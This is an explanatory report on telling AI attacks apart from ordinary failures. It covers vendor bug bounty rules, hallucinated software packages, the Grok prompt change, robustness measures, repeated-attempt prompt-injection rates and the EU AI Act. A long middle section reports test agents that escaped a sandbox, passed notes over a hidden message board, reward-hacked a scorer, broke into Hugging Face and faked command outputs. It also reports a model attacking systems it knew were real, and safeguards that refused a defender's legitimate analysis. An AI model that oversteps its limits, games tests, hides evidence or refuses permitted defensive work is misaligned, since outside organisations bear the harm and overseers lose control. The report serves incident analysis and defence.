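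Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers its consumer assistant, excludes these content issues from its usual awards under rules last revised in April 2026. It also excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker, and cases where the model appears to run code but does not. In a similar contest in February and March 2026, for the version of Copilot built into its office software, Microsoft excluded content that appeared "inaccurate, factually incorrect, or offensive".

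Google launched a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its developer has told it to refuse) and alignment issues. But the exclusion applies to injections that affect only content. Attacks that modify a victim's account or data are in scope, and OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples. In one, an injected prompt makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

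OpenAI made much the same distinction when it opened its bug bounty in April 2023. It excluded reports about the content of prompts and responses unless they had a further security impact that it could verify on one of its services. Its reason was that model safety problems are rarely discrete bugs with a direct fix.

| Report | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI (2023 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states something false | No bounty | No bounty, report it through the product | No bounty |
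| A jailbreak produces forbidden content | No bounty, but Microsoft may investigate | No bounty, report it through the product | No bounty |
| A prompt injection leads to an action | Accepted if it harms someone other than the attacker | Accepted if it changes a victim's account or data | Accepted if the security impact is verifiable |

These rules set out which reports a company will pay for, and they don't define what counts as an attack. Microsoft also refuses reports of denial-of-service attacks on Copilot, which overload a service until it stops working, though these are clearly attacks. NIST counts jailbreaks as attacks under misuse enablement. A company may not want to pay for reports of problems that are too common, too hard to fix or risky to test for. OpenAI has paid for jailbreaks when it wanted them. In July 2025, it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat the biological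 safeguards of its ChatGPT agent on ten test questions.

Bounty payments also change faster than definitions of an attack. In late 2024 Microsoft paid up to $30,000 for inference manipulation, its category for prompt injection and evasion. The current maximum for Copilot is $8,000, while injecting ordinary program code can still earn $30,000. In September 2025 Microsoft removed model manipulation from the award table altogether, although tampering with a model is still an attack.

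The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as getting it to answer a harmful question when the answer is already online. This criterion measures how much difference the product made, which has little to do with whether the user was attacking it.

An attack that harms an employer using a supplier's assistant may not qualify for the supplier's bounty. Suppose a recruiter asks Copilot to rank twenty CVs, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to rank it first. Copilot follows the instruction, so the employer interviews the wrong person. This is an attack under the three questions, but Microsoft might well decide that the report earns no bounty because Copilot leaked and sent nothing.

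### Invented software packages

Some false answers that would earn no bounty can help an attacker later. Programmers download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker publishes malicious code under one of the invented names, the next programmer who follows the model's advice will install it.

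Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem in *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security 2025). According to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026), they tested 16 models on around 40,000 programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and others written by language models. The models produced 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples, and the researchers checked the package names against lists of real ones. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The researchers counted 205,474 different invented names.

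Repetition matters more to an attacker than the average. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same name appeared every time. An attacker can therefore collect the names that models repeat and register them in advance.

Later studies have found the same behaviour with other models and languages, though the rates vary widely. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended were invented. The figure would have been 32.3% without a correction for Python's standard library, whose modules come with the language and so don't appear in the registry, which leads a simple check to count them as invented. Retrieval, which gives the model relevant reference material with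 the question, reduced the corrected rate to 11.5%. For the language Go, *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the addresses that models generated on the code-hosting site GitHub were invented. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes in its review of the early work that the rate depends on the model, its size and the programming language, so these figures may not apply to a particular coding assistant.

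Under the three questions, the same wrong answer from a model can count as an attack in one case and not in another. For example, the employer's developer asks a coding model for a package that extracts text from CVs, and it recommends one that doesn't exist. Nobody acted to cause this, so it is an accuracy failure, and the worst immediate result is an error message. A month later, a criminal registers the name. The model gives the next developer the same answer, but this time the package installs and copies the applicants' documents to a server abroad. Anyone may register an unclaimed name, but the criminal had no authority to run his code on the employer's machines. Confidentiality is lost, so this is an attack.

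This also defeats the obvious safeguard of checking whether a package exists. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) accounts for this by defining package hallucination to include any package first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, since the model couldn't have learned of it. Developers can likewise be suspicious of packages newer than the model recommending them.

*Importing Phantoms* also separates natural hallucinations, in which the model makes up a package name by itself, from induced ones, in which the prompt explicitly asks for code that uses a nonexistent package and the model complies. An induced hallucination is closer to an attack because someone has acted to produce it. But whether a hallucination was induced is a poor guide to the harm it causes, since a researcher can induce one on his own computer without harming anyone, while a natural one can lead to the theft of an archive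 of CVs.

### Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated internal policies and bypassed the review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

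If the account is accurate, this case passes all three questions more easily than the recruiter's edit did. Someone changed Grok's settings without authority to make it push a political subject, and it did. The change damaged the integrity of those settings. The attacker, if that is the right word, needed no special knowledge of machine learning. The failure was in ordinary change control, and it affected Grok's public answers within hours.

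But the verdict depends almost entirely on whether the edit to Grok's prompt was "unauthorised", and only xAI could say, because outsiders could see what Grok wrote but not who had permission to edit the prompt. The company didn't name the person who made the edit. Any company has a motive to blame an embarrassing instruction on a rogue employee, since otherwise it would have to defend the instruction as its own.

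In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update to code that fed into the bot. The company didn't claim that an outsider or a disobedient employee was responsible. To people reading X, this looked much like the May incident, since both times the chatbot suddenly started to write offensive things that nobody had asked for. But according to xAI, the May incident was an unauthorised act, while the July one was the company's mistake.

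### Does intent work as the criterion?

People have long sorted AI failures by whether they were intentional. Microsoft worked with Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center on a common vocabulary for both kinds because researchers had been using inconsistent terms.

Intent matters partly because it helps to decide who is responsible. An employer can dismiss a manager who falsified hiring records, and may want to call the police, but it would be unreasonable to treat an engineer's honest mistake the same way. Intent also affects what happens next. A nursing college that redesigns its certificate won't respond to the employer's updated model by redesigning it again, but an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another, so the team has to fix the weakness and expect the attacker to come back.

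Classifying failures by intent is difficult because intent is often unknown when a failure first appears. For example, Microsoft lists false or misleading AI-generated content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding" under information integrity, but a reviewer with a screenshot of a false answer cannot reliably tell whether anyone intended it.

OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* advises responders to classify an incident involving agents first by severity, scope and urgency, so they don't have to decide at the start whether it was an attack. They contain the damage before they have to identify the cause, which could be an adversarial input, a configuration error, the model's own behaviour, a compromised tool or poisoned memory. The advice also treats a changed prompt as a possible sign of either compromise or misconfiguration. Under this approach, the Grok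 team could have restored the old prompt before anyone knew who had changed it.

Responders also have to preserve the evidence before they know the cause. OWASP AI Exchange recommends a hold on the relevant logs so that routine deletion doesn't destroy them, and asks investigators to keep established facts separate from inference. These steps waste little effort if the failure turns out to be an accident, and the logs may be the only way to identify an attacker if there was one.

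The employer whose model has started to reject nurses is safer if it first assumes that an attack is possible. If the security team finds that the cause is only a new form of certificate, it has lost a few days. Mistaking an attack for drift can be much worse, because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. If somebody has been falsifying the recent hiring records, retraining will teach the model exactly what the attacker wanted it to learn.

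## Is it a security incident when an AI system breaks in without being told to?

The first question in the three-question test for an attack is whether a person acted to cause the failure, and with an agent the answer may be no. Suppose an employer tells its agent to confirm a nurse's certificate before booking her interview, but the nursing college's website blocks the agent. The agent searches the recruiters' old emails, finds a college administrator's password and logs in. The employer didn't ask for this and no applicant hid an instruction in a CV, but the agent still broke into the college's student records.

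In July 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' computers without permission, and that no outside attacker was directing them. Most advice on AI security treats the AI system as the target of an attack, so it does not clearly cover these cases.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to download. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had gained unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and digital keys that its services use. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole campaign to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company could not identify the model behind the agents, but thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or a freely downloadable model without safeguards.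 Either would be consistent with a criminal deliberately targeting the company, and Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

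OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, explains how this came about. The company had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct connection to the internet, but they had access to a service that supplied software packages. They found previously unknown flaws in this service that let them reach the internet. They also used the service to leave each other messages.

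| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin to leave each other notes and later reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices both late in the month. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the package service. OpenAI discovers that agents had taken control of it, repairs it and resumes testing. |
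| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems, until the company shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation, which leads to Hugging Face. |
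| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in when it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

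### What the agents were trying to do

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, a test, and said they had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical post-mortem, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's August report calls the behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

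METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came to a somewhat different conclusion. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts.

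To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that served as proof that it had broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted their flags and stopped, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

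METR had an AI tool label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The tool found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Its disagreement with OpenAI is fairly small, since both think the agents were cheating on a test, but the difference matters for predicting such behaviour. An agent seeking only the answers would have no reason to continue once it had them, yet many of these agents could already produce the right flag and kept going for days.

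Some tasks also gave the agents little chance of succeeding honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings in ways nobody intended.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. A few refused. One hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission.

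An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of this activity. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%. The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined and could redact non-public information, although METR says it stands by its conclusions.

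OpenAI told the agents to break into particular pieces of software, but they also broke into a company that had no part in the test, which nobody had told them to do.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review the records of 141,006 test runs. It found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, so they had no barrier to break through. The models used only basic techniques.

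The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The model had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

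Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the software around a model). That is fair for a model that had good reason to think its target was imaginary, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic admits that the distinction between the two kinds of failure is not perfectly sharp.

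### Three positions on the same event

An AI system's break-in is a security incident for the victim, even if nobody told the system to do it. An intruder read private data and took credentials without permission, so confidentiality was lost. Hugging Face had to remove the intruder, rebuild machines and replace keys whoever was responsible, and it began that work before it knew the cause. Two organisations in Anthropic's case hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, but they still had a breach to clean up.

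When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used an open model on its own machines instead. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were running with reduced safeguards.

For OpenAI, the developer, the break-in at Hugging Face was a failure of both alignment and containment. The models did something OpenAI didn't want, and the sandbox failed to stop them. CyberScoop reported that the company concluded that the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security. A developer has to find both causes because they need different fixes. A better sandbox would protect Hugging Face from the next model, but that model would be just as likely to try to cheat. Better training might make this less likely, but no developer can be sure it has worked.

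Part of the remedy fits neither category. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its public products, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself. Even a rare failure also matters when a company launches tens of thousands of agents.

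A regulator needs to know what caused the harm, who is answerable for it and whether it could happen again. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, whose entries do not represent its official views. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the unauthorised access to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Under NIST's division between attacks and other harms, Hugging Face would report a cybersecurity breach, while OpenAI would report the same event as an AI system acting without instructions. A regulator could easily count the event twice or fail to connect the two reports. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate how the motives behind the most serious ones arose in training.

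OWASP's guide is of limited help in classifying the event because it covers threats to AI systems and excludes the use of AI to attack others. The exclusion doesn't quite fit the event either, since nobody was using OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

The three-question test needs a small change to handle this case. Its first question is meant to rule out accidents, but an agent that collects credentials and works around obstacles has done more than malfunction, so the question should cover agents as well as people. The break-in at Hugging Face then counts as an attack, which is also what OpenAI and METR call it. The investigators should record separately that no person intended it.

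### Is the agent an insider threat?

An insider threat is a person who may use the access an organisation has given them to cause harm, such as a clerk who sells customer records. Comparing AI agents to insider threats is useful mainly to the developer, because OpenAI's agents were insiders on OpenAI's network but, to Hugging Face, were outsiders using other people's credentials.

Least privilege, the usual practice of giving people only the access they need, also works for AI agents. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for the package service, and in May they used it to build their first message board without exploiting any vulnerability. A company would expect similar trouble if it gave all its clerks one password.

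Monitoring also applies to AI models, and in one way it is easier than monitoring an employee, because software can read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI already had software that did this, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate after studying the incident, so the next one may be harder to catch.

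Agents can also tamper with the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the results of their own commands, though every case it noticed was an obvious small test. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received.

Incident response practices also apply to AI agents. An organisation can suspend an employee's account while it investigates him, and OpenAI now expects its staff to handle agents similarly. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They also have to clear up whatever the agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator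 access at OpenAI.

Companies also rely on honest colleagues to catch a dishonest insider, and that worked badly here. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined in. Copies of one model are likely to make the same bad decision, so having a second copy approve the first one's actions offers less protection than having a second clerk approve a colleague's. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. Some wrote that they had no way to report what they had seen, so developers could at least give agents a way to do so.

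The comparison with human insiders starts to fail on intent. A human insider usually wants money or revenge, so employers look for debts or grudges. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and many were also trying to help other agents, sometimes by giving up their own chance of passing. Vetting them for grudges would have given OpenAI no warning. The better warning signs were in the work it had given them, especially the combination of tasks that no model had ever solved and a very large allowance for trying to solve them.

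Deterrence fails too. A clerk may stay honest for fear of dismissal or prison, but shutting down the research model and locking away its files, as OpenAI did, does not deter the next model. Training is the nearest substitute, and in this case some of it had encouraged the wrong behavior. OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

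A court can't punish an agent either. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI describes its models' actions as unintended. A victim may have a better chance with a civil claim for carelessness, which doesn't require intent. If the employer's agent logs in to the nursing college with somebody else's password, the college will want an explanation from the employer, and will probably ask why an agent that books interviews could search old emails for passwords.

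## Does robustness to ordinary variation protect against an attacker?

Generalization robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate under natural variation in its input. A CV-screening model has it if it still gives the right labels when applicants send blurry scans, two-column layouts and certificates from colleges the employer has never heard of. Adversarial robustness is the ability to stay accurate when an attacker chooses the input. A model can have high generalization robustness and very little adversarial robustness, because it can be fooled by CVs that almost nobody would write by accident.

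Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of upgrading an X-ray machine. The new machine may format its images differently, so a model trained on the old images can start to make mistakes, even though nobody intended to fool it. An attacker might instead alter a few pixels in one image, too slightly for a doctor to notice, to produce a specific wrong diagnosis.

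### Average loss and worst loss

Researchers define both kinds of robustness with a loss, a number that shows how wrong an output is. In the simplest version, a right label has a loss of 0 and a wrong label a loss of 1, so the average loss is the share of wrong labels. Write x for an input, y for its right label and L(x, y) for the model's loss on it. The formulas that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use then amount to this:

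> Standard error = the average of L(x, y) over natural inputs
>
> Adversarial error = the average, over the same inputs, of the largest L(x + δ, y) for any δ in Δ

Here δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For a CV, Δ might include every way of inserting fifty or fewer hidden words.

Adversarial error can't be smaller than standard error if the attacker may leave the input unchanged. Making no change is then one of the options in Δ, so the largest loss for each CV is at least the loss on the original, and the same is true of the averages. Some tests leave that option out, and adversarial error can then be smaller. For example, if a tester takes only weak CVs and adds hidden text to all of them, a model that rejects every file with hidden text will make no errors on the test, though it may make many on ordinary CVs.

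In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, the model gave 60 wrong labels, so its standard error is 6%. Suppose that fifty hidden words could change the label to "interview" for 240 of the unsuitable applicants whom the model rejects. Its adversarial error would then be at least (60 + 240)/1,000, or 30%. The employer could not have worked this out from the 6%, because another model with the same standard error might have an adversarial error of 7%.

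Testing the model on more varied natural inputs doesn't show how well it will withstand an attacker, who looks for the inputs that produce the largest error. If the employer tests it on next year's applicants, or on scans from a cheaper scanner, the employer is still measuring average error, just over different inputs.

According to Nolte and colleagues, researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data, and count a smaller difference as better. This measure can also mislead. A model that rejected all 1,000 applicants in the pool would be right about 900 of them. Hidden text could not change its answers, so it would be perfectly robust by this measure, but it would be useless to the employer.

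### Does higher accuracy cost robustness?

Tsipras and colleagues invented a simple task in which an accurate model has to be fragile. Each example has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are almost pure noise, but each is very slightly correlated with the label. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that uses only them can be right more than 99% of the time.

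With 10,000 weak features, a lean of 0.03 is enough for accurate classification, even though the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses the lean and makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. The shift is far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an error rate of e on unperturbed inputs has an accuracy of at most 19e against this attacker. The factor of 19 is the odds that the strong feature is right, 0.95/0.05.

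| Standard accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The last row describes a classifier that uses only the strong feature. In hiring, the strong feature might be a nursing licence that the employer checks with the regulator, and the weak features might be the applicant's word choices. In the invented task, gaining the last four points of standard accuracy lowers accuracy under attack by at least 76 points. More training data would not help, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy comes from the data.

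Real data may not look like this, though there was some early evidence that it does. Su and colleagues compared 18 image classifier designs and found that the more accurate ones were more vulnerable to adversarial changes, according to *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019). But Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case altered inputs, could improve standard accuracy when training data was scarce. Other researchers think a model can be both accurate and robust, and Nolte and colleagues describe the debate as unsettled. So an employer shouldn't assume that an accurate model must be vulnerable to attacks, or accept a rise in standard accuracy as evidence that a model resists them.

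### One percent per attempt

Suppose a supplier finds that its language model follows a hidden instruction in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

When faults happen by chance, a 1% failure rate means that about one case in a hundred goes wrong, and the employer can plan to find and correct those cases. An attacker may need only one success. He can also reuse an input that worked, which may raise his success rate far above 1%. A reliability figure is an average over cases that nobody chose, so it does not measure security against an attacker who chooses his cases and learns from them.

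However, the attempts are rarely independent. A 1% success rate could mean that the attacker has a 1% chance in every situation, or that the model always fails in one situation out of a hundred and never in the others. In the second case, an attacker stuck in one of the other 99 situations could try 500 times and fail all 500 times. If situations differ in difficulty and the attacker doesn't learn, the formula overstates the attacker's average chance of success.

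Anthropic published an example in July 2026, in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer's graphical interface. Only 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

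The formula can also understate the danger, because an attacker who studies each failure can make his hundredth attempt much better than his first.

Independence matters for backup systems too. If two models each mislabel 1% of CVs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 0.01%. Tsipras and colleagues explain that an adversarial change that fools one model often fools another trained on similar data because both rely on the same weak features. A second model may therefore help a lot with ordinary errors but hardly at all with a CV designed to fool the first.

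Limiting the number of attempts is a more promising defence. OWASP AI Exchange recommends rate limits partly because many attacks depend on experiments, and it advises setting one limit per user and another for all users together. The overall limit matters for a public job form, where one person can apply under twenty names. But neither limit helps if the attacker can practise on the same or a similar model elsewhere. If the employer's agent runs on a language model that anyone can rent, an applicant can test 500 cover letters on that model and submit the one that worked.

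### What developers report about prompt injection

Some developers now publish how often prompt injection succeeds within different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a test of that older model by the security firm Gray Swan. Later figures come from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. Its attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to make AI agents leak data, delete files or move money. Anthropic published the newest results in September 2026, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

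| Model and source | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | 38% at 10, 99% at 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic (July) | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (September) | 0.4% | 3.6% at 10, 4.8% at 15 | 3.9% at 10, 5.8% at 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic (September) | 0.1% | 0.7% at 10, 1.0% at 15 | 1.0% at 10, 1.5% at 15 |

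The predictions in the last column are calculated from the single-attempt rates, assuming that attempts are independent, and rounding makes them rough for the lowest rates. In every row the real rate rises more slowly than predicted, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder than others, but the rise is still large. An employer that read only the single-attempt figure for Opus 4.5 would think that attackers rarely succeed, although a persistent attacker succeeded more often than not.

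These rates also depend heavily on the test. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker had a 2.0% chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts. The September figure for the same model was 4.8%, after Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks and Anthropic changed the setup. The type of task also matters. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

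The attacker's skill can matter even more. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, then runs it against newer models in the same scenarios. In the September results, 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. That version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts, and at least once in every scenario. Anthropic's probes, which inspect what an agent has read before it acts, reduced the rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

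Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers usually don't know the target's exact setup and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair point about most company software, but a weaker one about a job application form, where a stranger can guess roughly what the agent does and practise the attack elsewhere. In tests, attackers who adapt to a defence generally break it, even when it looks strong against a fixed list of known attacks.

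Customers can't yet compare suppliers easily. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave attack success rates for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's comparisons with rivals also need some caution, because it chose which results to publish and the rivals' models ran on public services that may have had different safeguards. The employer should ask any supplier how often an attacker who adapts succeeds after many attempts, on tasks like reading documents and sending email.

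### Defences that weaken other defences

A defence that works against one attack can make another easier. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) report in *SoK*, their survey of such side effects, that adversarial training makes models more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An attacker who did this to the screening system could learn that someone once applied for a job there, which she may not want her present employer to know.

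This is because a model tends to behave differently on records it was trained on, and an attacker can detect the difference. Adversarial training makes the difference larger. Duddu and colleagues propose that overfitting and memorisation lie behind most side effects of this kind. A model overfits when it does well on its training data but worse on new data. It memorises a record when its answer about that record depends on having seen it in training. A defence that changes either tendency also changes the model's exposure to attacks that exploit that tendency.

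| Defence | What it is for | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resisting evasion | Easier membership inference, and weaker protection for rare types of input |
| Removing outliers from training data | Resisting data poisoning | Lower accuracy, because some unusual records are genuine and useful |
| Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence | Protecting people in the training data | Lower accuracy, and probably easier evasion |
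| Training for equal treatment of groups | Fairness | Lower accuracy, and possibly easier membership inference for minority groups |

The privacy row is marked "probably" because its result was inferred rather than tested directly. Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that differential privacy leaves training records closer to the model's decision boundary, the line between one label and another, and that attackers need smaller changes to push such records across it. The fairness row is also an inference. Fairness training can make a model memorise some records from minority groups, and memorised records are easier targets for membership inference.

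The side effects can fall on the same people the employer already treats badly. Suppose the hiring records include only a handful of nurses who trained abroad. A filter that removes unusual records, in case somebody has planted them, could delete those nurses' records and leave the model with even fewer examples of people like them to learn from. The security team would see a cleaner data set. The employer can catch this problem by testing accuracy for each group before and after applying the filter.

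Researchers have not yet measured all these interactions. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing them, notes that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind them. Combining defences is a separate problem, because measures that work on their own can interfere with each other.

Anthropic describes a recent case of such interference. A classifier checks requests to Fable 5.1 for dangerous hacking content, and when it blocks one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the original Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse therefore sent users' work to a model that was easier to hijack. The comparison is imperfect, since the classifier determined which model answered each request, and the requests it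 blocked may have contained the harder attacks. The fallback made no real difference on the IPI benchmark, but a customer who tested Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the problem in coding.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to hiring systems from December 2027, treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate properties.

| Paragraph | Properties | What it requires |
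|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | The system achieves an appropriate level of each and performs consistently throughout its lifecycle |
| 2 | Accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics | The Commission encourages the development of benchmarks and ways to measure them |
| 3 | Accuracy | The instructions for use state the accuracy levels and the metrics |
| 4 | Robustness | The system is as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
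| 5 | Cybersecurity | The system is resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities |

Paragraph 1 sets no thresholds. Nolte and colleagues point out that it also doesn't define "consistently" or "lifecycle", so a provider can't tell how much a model's accuracy may vary from month to month.

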